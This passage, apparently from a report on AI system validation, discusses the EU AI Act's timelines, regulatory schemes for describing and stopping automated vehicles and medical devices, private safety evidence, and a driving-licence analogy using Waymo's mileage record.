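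The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as passed, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

An eye-screening tool can have a narrow intended purpose, such as grading photographs of adults with diabetes taken with certain cameras. Using it on a child is then plainly misuse. A chat assistant's purpose might be "to answer questions and help with writing", which covers both a pharmacist and a twelve-year-old asking about a painkiller. Because this purpose excludes almost nothing, it gives testers little guidance on what to test. The provider could add "not for medical advice", but it can foresee that people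 will ask for medical advice anyway.

The Act handles this partly by regulating general-purpose models separately. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. If another company turns such a model into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, that company takes on the provider's duties for that system. Validation is then the job of a company that knows the system's purpose. But when a parent asks a chat assistant what dose of medicine to give a child, no such company is involved.

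### Who describes, who responds and who can stop it

| Scheme | Who describes the environment | What happens when it changes | Who may stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The maker, with review by an authority | The maker monitors, reports and updates its safety measures | The maker, or an authority that withdraws approval |
| US road rules | The company, within any limits a state sets | The company updates its cars, and NHTSA may investigate | The company, NHTSA through a recall, or some states through permits |
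| FDA device review | The maker, in the intended use it submits | Planned changes go ahead, while other major changes need review | The maker, the FDA, or the hospital using the device |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, in the intended purpose | The provider monitors, and a major unplanned change needs a new assessment | The provider, the organisation using the system, or a national authority |

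In every scheme, the maker writes the description because it knows most about the system, but it may know much less about later changes where the system is used. When a hospital opens a cancer ward, its managers know that the mix of patients has changed, but the maker of its early-warning tool may find out only when the tool's results get worse. If hospitals had to report such changes, makers would probably learn of them sooner than through their own monitoring.

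The power to stop a system is most useful to somebody who can act quickly. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways one day after the incident at the rolling roadblock, and the hospital getting too many false sepsis alerts could switch them off without asking a regulator, but a recall usually takes longer.

### Private evidence

The maker also chooses the evidence in its safety case and usually keeps it private. If it never thought of unlit streets when planning its tests, it probably won't mention them there either. AAMVA (2026), an association of American officials who license drivers and vehicles, wants independent reviews of safety cases, public summaries and regular updates based on experience.

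The UN rules partly answer this criticism by requiring independent audits and letting authorities question the evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outsiders add much, arguing that third-party review is also subjective, that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to judge complex systems, and that disclosure could expose confidential information. It also argues that makers already have a reason to define an operational design domain (ODD) precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work.

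These replies are strongest against the idea that an outsider could redo the maker's analysis. But the reviewer who asked about street lamps only needed to know where the recordings came from. A public summary could state the conditions tested, the number of tests and the failures without revealing how the model works. Makers do have an incentive to define the operational design domain precisely, but they also earn more from a wider one, and a precise description can still omit something important.

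Sifakis prefers China's compliance tests to the American practice of letting companies publish their own statistics. He told 肖 that such tests might slow the technology down but would be an advantage in the long run. The tests prevent a company from choosing only flattering evidence. But his objection to simulated mileage also applies to these tests, because nobody has shown that a government's list of scenarios covers the dangerous ones.

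### The driving-licence analogy

All of this can seem excessive when a person in Britain gets a driving licence after a practical test of about 40 minutes. Learners don't have to describe every condition they may meet or show that they can handle a flooded road.

The practical driving test alone is weak evidence that someone drives safely. If a learner drives 15 miles without a serious error, the 3/n formula puts the upper limit on their error rate at one serious error every five miles. Examiners can accept such a short test because they already know a lot about people. A learner has spent at least 16 or 17 years seeing objects, guessing what other people intend and avoiding injury. Millions of earlier drivers have passed similar tests, and their crash records show how people who pass usually drive.

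A driving examiner can assume, without checking, that a learner who stops for somebody in a red coat will also stop for somebody in a yellow one. The same assumption isn't safe for a learned component. The perception system that Koopman's team studied, for example, had trouble with people in yellow. Before a short driving test could be used to assess a car that relies on a learned component, there would have to be evidence that passing the test predicts driving well.

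Driver licensing does offer a partial model. Many places restrict new drivers at first, for example by limiting night driving or passengers, because they crash more often than experienced drivers. AAMVA suggests that automated vehicles similarly start in well-mapped, controlled places and expand to others as evidence accumulates.

A fleet can also build up a driving record. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, so Waymo's 271.3 million miles equal about 417 such lifetimes. That record is far better evidence than any driving test, but a new company's first car has no such record, and a new software release has only part of one. A fault in a release can also affect thousands of cars at once, whereas a bad driver who passes the test drives only one.
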